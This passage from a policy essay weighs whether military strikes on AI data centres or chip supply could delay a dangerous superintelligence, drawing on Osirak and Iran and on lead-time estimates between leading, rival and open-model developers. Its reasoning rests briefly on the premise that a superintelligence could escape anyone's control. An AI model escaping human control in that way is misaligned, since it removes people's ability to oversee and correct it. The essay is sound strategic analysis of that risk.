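Someone looking at the building from outside cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, much as they cannot tell whether an enrichment plant is making reactor fuel or bomb material. That is why the draft treaty provides for inspectors to go inside.

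A data centre is also a weaker chokepoint than Osirak was. Iraq could not replace its reactor because France would not rebuild it, but one data centre can often do the work of another. If a company with ten equal data centres lost four of them, a training run that would have taken three months would take five, assuming the company could use the remaining six just as efficiently. The attack would destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment and delay the run by two months.

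After a strike, an AI company would probably still have its researchers, its methods and copies of its trained models. A trained model is like the uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent before the bombing, in that most of the work is already done and the owner can keep the product somewhere else. Unlike uranium, a model can be copied, so the company can store it in several countries at once.

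The factories that make advanced chips are a better chokepoint. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That would slow the replacement of damaged data centres, but chips already in use would keep running. Stopping chip production in Taiwan would also cut off most of the world's supply, including the attacker's own. Export controls can withhold chips from one country at far less risk, though they work more slowly.

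### How long would one strike hold back everyone else?

Israel wanted to keep Iraq from getting a bomb, regardless of how close other countries were to getting one. A government that fears Chinese or American dominance could think about AI the same way. But if the fear is that a superintelligence could escape anyone's control, slowing one developer is not enough, because the next one could cause the same disaster.

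In that case, the delay can be no longer than the target's lead over the nearest developer that the strike leaves alone. Suppose the leading company is two months from building a dangerous system. Its closest competitor is three months behind it, and the best developer of open models, which anyone can download, is four months behind it. A strike then sets the leading company back two years.

| Who the strike stops | Who gets there first | Months until a dangerous system | Delay gained |
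|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The leader | 2 | None |
| The leader | The closest competitor | 5 | 3 months |
| Every developer of closed models | The best open developer | 6 | 4 months |

The other figures are invented, but the four-month gap comes from Edwards and Emberson, who estimated that open and closed models were about that far apart in May 2026. That is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues expect an American pause to gain.

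The true delay could be longer. Open developers learn from the closed models they are trying to match, so they might slow down if the leaders disappeared. Companies also keep some of their best models private for a while, so open models may be further behind those than behind the released ones. And a downloaded model is not enough for an intelligence recursion, which would probably also need a great deal of computing power.

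The estimate could also be too favourable to the attacker. Every open model already released would survive the strike, so developers everywhere could start from roughly where the leader had been four months earlier. Some of the leader's staff might join them. Hatz also describes a model of technology races in which Stafford and colleagues (2022) found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous. Removing the leader would leave developers who were much closer to each other than they had been to the leader.

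Scher and colleagues think that an agreement between the United States and China, even without enforcement elsewhere, might hold for a couple of years before another country caught up, about four times as long as an American pause alone. This is a rough guess but a plausible one, because the agreement would cover the most advanced companies in both countries, including the Chinese ones that release open models. To get the same result by force, a government would have to attack all of these companies and keep attacking as they rebuilt.

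### Would the target try harder?

After the raid on Osirak, Saddam gave his scientists far more money and moved the work to secret sites. Syria did not try again. Iran has not openly rebuilt its plants, though outsiders cannot be sure what it is doing. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests that attacks on advanced programmes are more likely to harden a government's resolve. This is still unproven, but if she is right, attacking the American or Chinese AI industry could make either government more determined to continue, and both countries have the people and money to start again.

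A strike could also persuade a sceptical government that superintelligence matters. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford doubt that governments have the foresight to take drastic action against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies already understand the danger. If Delaney and Wildeford are right, a government that had treated AI as an ordinary industry might conclude from an attack that its enemy knew something it did not, and take over the laboratories.

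A government whose AI programme was attacked would probably do what governments with nuclear programmes did after 1981, and duplicate, bury or hide whatever it could. This would slow its work, because large data centres are difficult to bury and smaller ones would be less efficient. But other countries would also lose the visibility that MAIM depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country that hardened its sites and refused to negotiate would be confirming its "belligerent intentions". However, a country that had just been attacked would harden its sites even if it only wanted to defend itself, and its rivals could not reliably tell whether its intentions were defensive or belligerent.
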